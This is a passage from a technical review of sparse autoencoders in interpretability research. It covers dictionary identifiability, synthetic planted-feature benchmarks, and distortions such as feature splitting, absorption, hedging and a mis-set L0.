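3. Training gets closer and closer to the lowest loss possible on its data.
4. All the dictionaries that minimise the population loss have the same directions, up to order, and are clearly separated from any alternative.

The fourth assumption is identifiability itself. Ghosh and colleagues don't prove it, so their theorem can't show that an SAE on a real network has a single best dictionary. But if SAEs with the same design still disagree after training on an enormous amount of data, the theorem implies that either training is failing to reach the best dictionary or there is no single best one.

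### Unique but wrong

Even a unique best dictionary may differ from the network's features. Suppose a network represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a labrador. Ordinary dogs then lie at (1, 0) and labradors at (1, 1). With latents for "dog" and "labrador", the L1 penalty is 1 for an ordinary dog and 2 for a labrador. If the second latent points diagonally instead, the penalty for a labrador falls to 1.41 and the penalty for an ordinary dog doesn't change. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the second has the lower loss. It has one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs, but none for the network's general "dog" feature.

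In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proved a general version of this without assuming anything about how the data arose. If one latent fires only when another does, the pair can't be part of an optimal dictionary unless their directions coincide. Independent sparse features are stable. He checked 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, and found no pair that violated his condition on the kind of text used for training, though some did on German text, French text and computer code. The absence of nested latents in a dictionary therefore doesn't show that the network has no nested features.

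The best dictionary also depends on how many latents there are. If two features often occur together, a latent for the combination reduces the L1 loss in the same way as the labrador latent. Dorrell shows that the best dictionary gains more of these latents as it gets wider, until every ray of data (all the points in one direction from a common centre) has its own. His analysis assumes the best possible latent strengths for each input, which an ordinary encoder may not achieve. But it suggests that researchers should ask whether a dictionary is unique *for a given width and penalty*.

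### The geometry each encoder can handle

The encoder imposes further limits because its form restricts the regions of activation space in which a latent can fire. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out these regions for three common designs.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose two concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 3. Any latent that picks up the nearer one by its direction will also fire on the farther one.

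In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires depends on the scores of the others. The regions where latents fire are therefore more flexible and suit concepts that differ in angle. But the SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, which works well only if all concepts need about the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters were too close to the origin for a flat cut to isolate. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a cluster that a flat cut could isolate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did rather poorly on both. In another test, five clusters each filled between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained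 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs adjusted the number of active latents.

They also built an SAE, called SpaDE, that compares an activation with stored points by distance. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test, though it sometimes split a cluster in two. The clusters were designed to break the other SAEs' assumptions, and SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts lie at different distances, so this result isn't evidence that SpaDE is the right instrument for language models. The tests do show that one design may miss a latent that another finds because of the shape of the region where the concept lies, so the miss alone is weak evidence that the latent is an artifact.

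### Features that fill a plane or a curve

All of these SAEs describe activations with single directions, but some concepts seem to need more than one. In the standard example, Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Hindupur and colleagues, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. The circle with no preferred axes therefore occurs in real language models.

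Sparsity does a poor job of singling out one dictionary when the data lie on a circle. If the latents are evenly spaced and can only have positive strengths, as in most SAEs, the average L1 penalty for a point on the circle is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen. Splitting the latents further always lowers it, and at each of these sizes, rotating the whole set leaves the average unchanged. A quantity that varies smoothly, such as temperature, gives no natural point at which to stop splitting. The days of the week are a milder case because they form seven separate groups, so it is natural to stop at one latent per day.

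The uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't apply when several latents share a plane, because some combination of any three of them cancels to zero, which violates the theorem's requirement that lengths match strengths.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do with such shapes, including curved ones, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole curve and represents every point on it. In *shattering*, different latents cover different stretches of the curve. In *dilution*, many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

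They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs came closest to capture with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the SAEs split the shapes among unrelated latents, and with more, they moved towards dilution.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and kept only the ones with an explained variance above 0.85. No design achieved compact capture, because the SAEs used many more latents for each curve than its dimensions required. For calendar years, for example, most SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

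Some evidence suggests that the model uses these curves. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. So a latent that fires from about 1985 to 1995 could be tracking something the network uses, while the exact years at which it starts and stops firing are a product of the SAE. Another SAE might instead have a latent that covers 1990 to 2000 and reconstruct the activations equally well. Bhalla and colleagues think this could explain part of the instability researchers see when they retrain SAEs. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't measure how much of the instability it explains.

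If the curve is the feature, a researcher needs to find all the latents that cover it. Similarity of direction is a poor guide, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different ways. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried several ways of grouping them. Cosine similarity between directions failed, but statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, recovered the groups. They consider this a workaround, since latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Where it works, though, the group is better to test than a single latent, because a different SAE could divide the curve at other points and still have a group of latents that covers it.

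## Calibration on synthetic data with planted features

Identifiability theorems describe what an SAE could recover if the data met certain conditions and training found the best dictionary. Researchers test what trained SAEs recover by building artificial activations from directions they chose and checking whether the SAEs find those directions.

### The procedure

A test has five steps:

1. Choose the directions of the planted features, usually at random and with many more directions than dimensions.
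2. Choose how often each feature is on, how strong it is when it is on, and whether features fire independently or in patterns.
3. Generate activations. For each one, draw the set of features that are on, draw a strength for each of them, and add up their directions multiplied by those strengths.
4. Train an SAE on the activations alone, without the directions or the record of which features were on.
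5. Match the latents to the planted features and score the match.

Tests are much easier to repeat under many conditions with synthetic data than with a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can generate about 300,000 activations a second from 16,384 planted features, and training an SAE on 200 million of these activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

### Scoring the match

Suppose three planted features lie along the three coordinate axes, and an SAE learns the latents A = (0.8, 0.6, 0), B = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). Each latent has length one, so its coordinates are its cosine similarities with the corresponding features. A and B are both closest to the first feature. If each latent were matched to its nearest feature, the average cosine similarity would be 0.92, even though no latent has a similarity above 0.6 with the second feature.

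The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by using the one-to-one pairing of latents and features with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. Here it pairs B with the first feature, A with the second and C with the third, for a total of 0.96 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.56. Swapping A and B would give only 2.08. The MCC is the average over the pairs, 2.56/3, or 0.85. With thousands of latents, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. If there are fewer latents than features, the average covers only the matched pairs, so features without a partner don't lower the score.

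A simpler measure counts each planted feature as recovered if its similarity to the closest latent exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the SAE above recovers the first and third features but not the second.

The F1 score measures how well a latent's firing matches a planted feature's, rather than how well their directions match. Suppose a planted feature is on in 100 of 1,000 activations, and the latent matched to it fires on 150, including 90 of those 100. Precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, is 90/150, or 0.6. Recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches, is 0.9. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.72. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare each latent with the planted feature nearest to it in direction and average the scores over all latents. They also report how many different features the latents cover,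 because two latents that track the same feature can both score well.

A latent can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it points exactly in the planted direction but fires too often, its similarity is 1 and its F1 is low. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that raising L0 lowered F1 for most SAE designs, while MCC held steady or rose. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents in toy models that match a planted direction but have no causal effect, partly because some features in those models point in opposite directions and the encoder passes only positive scores. A claim that an SAE "recovers" planted features is therefore incomplete without the score and the threshold.

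### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made early use of planted features in 2022. They supplied the features as inputs to tiny networks, so they could see how the networks arranged them. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) later proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of such networks. Also in 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested SAEs on synthetic data and measured recovery by the similarity between each planted feature and its nearest latent.

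Korznikov and colleagues report that most later tests of this kind planted only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. They therefore planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with directions drawn at random. Features fired independently, about 20 at a time, with strengths that varied moderately around 1.

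They used two patterns of firing rates. In the first, every feature was on in 0.625% of activations. In the second, which is closer to what researchers see among the latents of real SAEs, the rates ran from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on each dataset and gave them every advantage in the settings: 3,200 latents, the same as the number of features, and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.34.)

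With equal rates, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK SAE recovered three of 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The last three SAEs still had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

When features occurred at unequal rates, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

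Someone judging a single latent mainly needs to know what share of latents match real features. Each of these SAEs had 3,200 latents. If every recovered feature had one matching latent, more than 2,900 latents in each of the three weaker designs matched no planted feature, so a latent picked at random from one of those dictionaries would very probably be an artifact.

The same results look better when features are weighted by how often they fire. In the second dataset, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. So if TopK recovered exactly the most common features, each one it missed fired in fewer than one in 1,100 activations, and together they made up about 1% of all firings. The three weaker designs missed a much larger share.

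The cutoff for those three would be about one activation in 35. This number doesn't carry over to language models, where Bricken and colleagues found a latent that tracked Arabic script, which appears in only about one token in 770. But whatever the cutoff, an SAE trained on a language model is probably also more likely to find common features than rare ones.

### SynthSAEBench

Real features are unlikely to fire independently. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Its strength rises and falls with its parent's, and features with the same parent never fire together. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set. Firing rates range from about 0.05% to 40%, and on average 34 features fire at once.

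Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five SAE designs at several values of L0 between 15 and 45, with five seeds for each.

The Matryoshka SAE did best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of about 0.78, although its reconstruction was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly to each other on every measure. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe, a simple classifier, for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labelled examples of when the feature was on. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. A single weighted sum of the activations could therefore recover information about when each feature fired that the SAEs failed to extract.

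That gap has since closed on this benchmark. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes giving the problem to an AI agent and occasionally making suggestions. The agent reached an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that makes a first guess, checks what the guess fails to reconstruct and corrects it once. Bart Bussmann, whose agents worked on the same task, reports an F1 of 0.989 from a method that switches off any latent whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction.

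MCC is harder to raise. When Chanin gave an SAE the true firing of every feature, so it only had to learn the directions, it still reached an MCC of about 0.87. The SAE had latents for a quarter of the features, so each direction probably shifted to make up for features that had no latent, a distortion called hedging.

Chanin suspects that some of these gains are specific to this dataset, and attempts to confirm them on language models have given mixed results. The corrective encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark. An instrument tuned on one known signal may get better at detecting only that signal, which is a familiar problem with calibration.

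Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "controlled lower-bound test". They argue that a design which fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real network, where some features may not be directions. This is right about the form of the features, but synthetic data can be harder than a real network in other ways. They calculate that the planted directions in SynthSAEBench overlap with each other more than 10 trillion random directions would in a 6,000-dimensional space, and large language models have activations with at least that many dimensions. A design that fails on SynthSAEBench might therefore do better on a real network whose features overlap less.

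### How close the tests are to the limit

If too many features are active at once, even someone who knows all their directions may be unable to tell which ones are active. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) explains that compressed sensing theory guarantees the features' strengths are recoverable when the number of dimensions is at least on the order of k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, k ln(n/k) is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and the activations have 100 dimensions. The rule omits a constant factor, so the near-equality is not significant, but the test is clearly close to the limit and may be beyond it.

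Suppose an ordinary encoder uses the planted directions as its patterns and every active feature has a strength of 1. An active feature then scores 1 plus interference from the other 19 active features, while an inactive feature scores interference alone. The interference has a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, so dozens of the 3,180 inactive features score above 1 by chance. By this rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 highest-scoring features are active.

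In this test, an SAE could have a perfect dictionary and still fire mostly the wrong latents. TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions were learnable from the data, presumably because errors on single activations average out over millions of them. So the other three designs did not fail because information was missing. But near the limit, a small weakness in training may ruin the result, so their failure is weaker evidence about SAEs in easier conditions. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are correlated, but this overlooks that a real network has many more dimensions.

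A smaller experiment was further from the limit. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight on at a time, and trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty under ten combinations of settings. Its strict standard for success required every planted feature to have its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. No SAE met this standard, and in the best combination an average of only 3.6% of the features had such a latent. The typical feature's nearest latent had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. Doubling the length of training changed almost nothing. None of a further 3,300 SAEs, trained in the more usual way over a wider range of settings, recovered every feature, though a third of them had too few latents to do so.

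The table compares the three tests. The last column repeats the calculation above, treating all features as independent and equally strong.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once (k) | k ln(n/k) | Active features among the k highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101 | about 7 of 20 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | up to 8 | 28 | between 5 and 6 of 8 |
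| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 | about 30 of 34 |

Nobody knows where a language model would belong in this table, because we don't know how many features it has or how many are active at once. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, have 2,304 dimensions. If the model had a billion features, k ln(n/k) would reach 2,304 with about 150 of them active. That number is within the range of L0 that researchers commonly choose for SAEs on this model, so a real network may also operate fairly near the limit.

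### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

All three tests produced SAEs that reconstructed well and recovered badly. There are at least three ways for this to happen.

Explained variance depends mostly on common features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where features occur at unequal rates, a dictionary could miss 92% of the features and still explain about 55% of the variance by getting the others right. Its remaining latents need only approximate the rest of the signal. A feature that is on once in 100,000 activations has almost no effect on the average error, so training is unlikely to give it a latent.

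An SAE can also reconstruct well by using too many latents at once. Plascencia's SAEs had almost no reconstruction error, but they used between about 75 and 125 latents per activation, at least ten times the true number. Since the activations had only 64 dimensions, nearly any 64 directions would have been enough to rebuild them exactly, given free choice of the strengths. The penalties in this experiment were evidently too weak, or worked too slowly, to make the SAEs sparse. It is therefore a good demonstration that low error proves nothing by itself, but it says less about an SAE whose L0 is close to the truth. (Alignment with the planted features was best at the second-strongest of the five penalties, so a still stronger penalty might not have solved the problem either.)

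Even with the right L0, a large dictionary has so many directions that some will fit any activation by chance. Matching-pursuit SAEs show this most clearly. Instead of using a separate encoder, such an SAE picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made k choices. In SynthSAEBench, this design had the best reconstruction of the five but poor MCC and F1.

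To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features were more crowded and the other designs explained less of the variance. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. In a crowded space, some direction is usually close to whatever the earlier choices left unexplained, whether or not the corresponding feature is on.

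Random directions give an estimate of the size of this effect. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a similarity of about 0.34, so it accounts for 0.34², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. Twenty such choices in a row would account for well over half, even with no correct direction in the dictionary. An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents in one step, so it can't fit these chance similarities as well, which may be an advantage. Chanin's agent ran into the same effect. Its corrective encoder worked best with one correction, and more than three raised explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well.

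If a researcher has two SAEs for the same network, the one with the lower error doesn't necessarily have the more trustworthy latents. In SynthSAEBench, using error to choose between the Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs would have led to the wrong choice.

### Why the two studies rank the designs differently

TopK came first in the tests of Korznikov and colleagues, far ahead of Matryoshka, but Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench. This is partly because SynthSAEBench didn't include a plain TopK SAE, but that doesn't explain why Matryoshka beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in SynthSAEBench and not in the other study.

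The data are a likely explanation. A Matryoshka SAE's early latents are trained to reconstruct the input on their own. This should help when broad features contain narrower ones, as in SynthSAEBench's trees, because it rewards keeping a latent for "dog" in general. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are independent, so none of them is broad. When they all occur at the same rate, none is more common than the rest either, and training the early latents this way can only hurt performance.

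However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench's data, and Matryoshka came last there too, so nested features can't be the whole explanation. With L0 set to 20, the average similarity between features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Raising L0 to 100 improved all four scores but didn't change the order.

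The most likely remaining cause is how each team trained its SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their JumpReLU SAEs for synthetic data. They also added a term to the Matryoshka loss, applied separately to each group of latents, to revive latents that have almost stopped firing. They found that this clearly improved the result, especially at low L0. The scores also differ, since MCC requires one-to-one pairs and an average of nearest-latent similarities doesn't. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

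The ranking can also change with the data. Matryoshka kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. But when they made each feature's strength vary much more, the plain L1 design had the best MCC, and they don't know why.

Results from language models fit SynthSAEBench somewhat better. In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual indirect measures but much better at separating concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that TopK's advantage carried over to real activations, where TopK SAEs with partly random weights did about as well as fully trained ones. They conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of their simplified setup. That seems a little too strong, since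 TopK also led on SynthSAEBench's more complicated data, but their finding is a good reason not to trust a latent just because a TopK SAE produced it. Each calibration applies to a particular training recipe and kind of data, and the SAE design is only part of that recipe.

### Calibrating the benchmark scores

With a real network, researchers can't calculate MCC or F1 against the true features, so they use substitutes such as the tests in SAEBench. Planted features can be used to check these substitutes. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's data, built synthetic versions of three of the tests, and compared the results with MCC and F1. He also constructed a perfect SAE, whose directions and firing exactly matched those of the 4,096 most common features. A sound test should give the perfect SAE the top score.

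The spurious correlation removal test measures how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as a link between a profession and a gender, from a classifier. At the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE. When the test deleted 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the classifiers for related classes. At its usual setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with MCC.

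Sparse probing did much better. It measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents, and its scores generally rose with MCC. But when the classifier could use 16 latents to detect a single planted feature, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So a researcher who finds that a handful of latents detects recipes almost perfectly has learned that information about recipes survives in the SAE's output, but little about whether any of those latents points in the right direction.

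Chanin could not check automated interpretability scores in this way, because planted features come without any text.

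## How dictionary size and sparsity settings distort features

Some SAE errors are systematic and depend on two settings that a researcher has to choose, the number of latents and L0. These settings can distort latents even if every feature is a direction and training finds the lowest possible loss.

### Splitting

A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower latents in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a small SAE and three in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Splitting can reduce the loss because a narrower latent's direction can more closely match the activations it covers.

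Splitting is easy to test for when labelled examples exist. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used the first letter of a word because it is simple to label. For each letter, they trained a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted a split. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a second latent barely improved the classifier for N but clearly improved the one for L, because one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital "L".

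Both L latents correspond to something real about the words, so this split is harmless unless a researcher mistakes one of them for the whole feature. Splits were more common in SAEs with a low L0.

### Absorption

In absorption, a latent for a general feature does not fire on particular cases, and a more specific latent fires instead. The "labrador" latent that took over the "dog" direction earlier is an example.

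Suppose a parent feature is on in 20% of inputs and its child is on in 5%, always together with the parent. Their directions, p and q, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when it is on. The true dictionary contains p and q. Another dictionary contains p and the merged direction (p + q)/√2.

| Input | Share of inputs | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
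| Parent alone | 15% | p at strength 1 | p at strength 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | p and q, each at strength 1 | merged latent at strength 1.41 |
| Neither | 80% | nothing | nothing |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. The true one has an L0 of 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25, and its average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is also 0.25. The merged one never needs two latents at once, so its L0 is 0.20, and its L1 penalty is 0.15 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.221. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any positive λ.

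An ordinary encoder can produce this result. If the parent latent's pattern is p − q, its score is 1 when the parent appears alone and 0 when the child is there too. Training can also get there gradually. If the child latent has moved only half as far, to the direction of q + ½p, the L1 penalty is already down to 0.231. Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty falls steadily along such a path. (They let the directions change length, so in their version it falls to 0.20.)

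The proof compares dictionaries only along this one path, so it doesn't establish that the best overall dictionary absorbs features, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. But Plascencia cites a separate proof that the best dictionary does absorb, for two nested features and the best possible strengths. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that nested concepts lead to absorption at partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder improves nothing.

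So the objective rewards the error, and every training run can repeat it.

Matching latents to planted features by direction may not reveal the problem either. The merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each true direction, so it passes a threshold of 0.7 and counts as a recovery of the child. The parent latent points in exactly the right direction, so both features would count as recovered. A stricter threshold of 0.8 would reject the merged latent but not the parent latent. Comparing when the parent latent fires with when the parent feature is present would show that the latent misses a quarter of the inputs that contain the parent, giving it a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.75.

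Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in trained SAEs with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), it merged their directions. Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied somewhat, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 with both features on at full strength, and not at all when the parent's strength was 0.75. Even when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at only 0.67 when both were on.

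A language model example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One SAE has a latent that detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", though the model can give that word's first letter, and a latent for variants of "short" fires instead. That latent's cosine similarity with the direction of a "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

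Chanin and colleagues then deleted the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the answer "S" fell. The effect was far larger than for any other latent, but it largely vanished when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The network was therefore still using the fact that "short" starts with S, and the exception existed only in the SAE. The top examples of either latent would not have revealed the exception.

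The test for how common absorption is looks for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fire. It counts a case as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 35% of the words that the probe got right, with higher rates in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The true rates are probably higher, since the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The test also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a different token.

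Training may not merge features even when merging would lower the loss. In most of Plascencia's runs, some or all of the planted features were in parent-child pairs, yet no SAE had a latent that met a strict definition of a merged pair. These SAEs recovered so few features of any kind that the result is only weak evidence about SAEs that work well enough to have recognisable latents.

### Hedging

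An SAE with too few latents mixes features for a different reason. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the same parent and child. If the latent points along p, it misses the child entirely, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards q, the error falls to 0.035, because it captures part of the child, although it reconstructs the parent slightly wrongly when the parent appears alone. The tilted latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the parent and 0.29 with the child.

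Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent SAEs on two planted features and found this kind of mixing whenever the features were nested or correlated. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty could prevent the mixing when the correlation was positive and mild, but not when the features were nested or negatively correlated.

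Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term. Hedging requires only that features be correlated, and most features in language are probably correlated with many others. It also gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower, so shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging.

The test for hedging is to add latents and see whether the old ones change. If an old latent includes part of a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original on the same text. They measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted within the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the shift within the space spanned by 64 random directions.

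The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below, but still present at the largest size. In one case, a newly added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction had tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. The two are a plausible parent and child, and the example shows how the test can point to which latents a missing feature had affected.

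Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The first latents must reconstruct the input without the others, which discourages gaps in general latents. But such a small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder pattern, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can offset each other. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the early groups in the loss, and in a toy model with one parent and three children, the errors nearly cancelled at a weight of 0.25. A milder reduction improved several benchmark scores on Gemma 2 2B. However, no single weight can cancel the errors for every feature.

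*Tree SAE* (2026) describes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy that scored better than Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption with a small dictionary and about the same with a large one. Measured absorption therefore depends on the SAE's design and size as well as on how the network's features are nested.

### Wrong directions from a wrong L0

If L0, the number of latents active per input, is set below the number of features that are really active, the best latents no longer match the true directions. Researchers often overlook this and treat L0 as a matter of preference between simpler descriptions at lower values and better reconstruction at higher ones.

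A tight sparsity limit can give an SAE lower error with distorted features than with the true ones. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone in 10% of inputs and together in another 10%, and the SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If the latents match the true directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are on, and the average squared error is 0.1. If each latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards the other feature, the error falls to 0.059.

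*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed the same effect with 50 correlated planted features in 100 dimensions, where an average of 11 features were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. Comparing the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, as papers on SAE design usually do, would therefore lead someone to reject the correct dictionary.

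This distortion comes from setting L0 too low, not from bad luck in training. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. They also proved that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low.

Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but in the 50-feature test many latents remained correct at an L0 of 18. This mixing is also easier to undo than the mixing caused by a low L0. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training ended with the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

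To find a suitable L0 for a real network, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at a range of values and measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents in each SAE. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at sparse probing around that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if the figure is right, a large share of the latents people have studied mix several features.

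The figure of 200 is less certain than the toy results. The overlap curve for one layer of Gemma is almost flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The method also assumes that real features are nearly perpendicular, but the days of the week, which lie on a circle, are not. The first-letter latents in *A is for Absorption* were cleanest at L0 values below 200, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Different features may need different settings. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the value was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

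Someone judging a single latent can double L0 and check whether the latent's direction or firing changes a lot. If it does, the latent's details depend on the L0 setting. This test doesn't require deciding which L0 is right.

### Stitching and decomposing dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers can't expect to reach a final list of features by training ever larger SAEs, as they might if larger dictionaries only refined smaller ones. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of parts that don't divide further.

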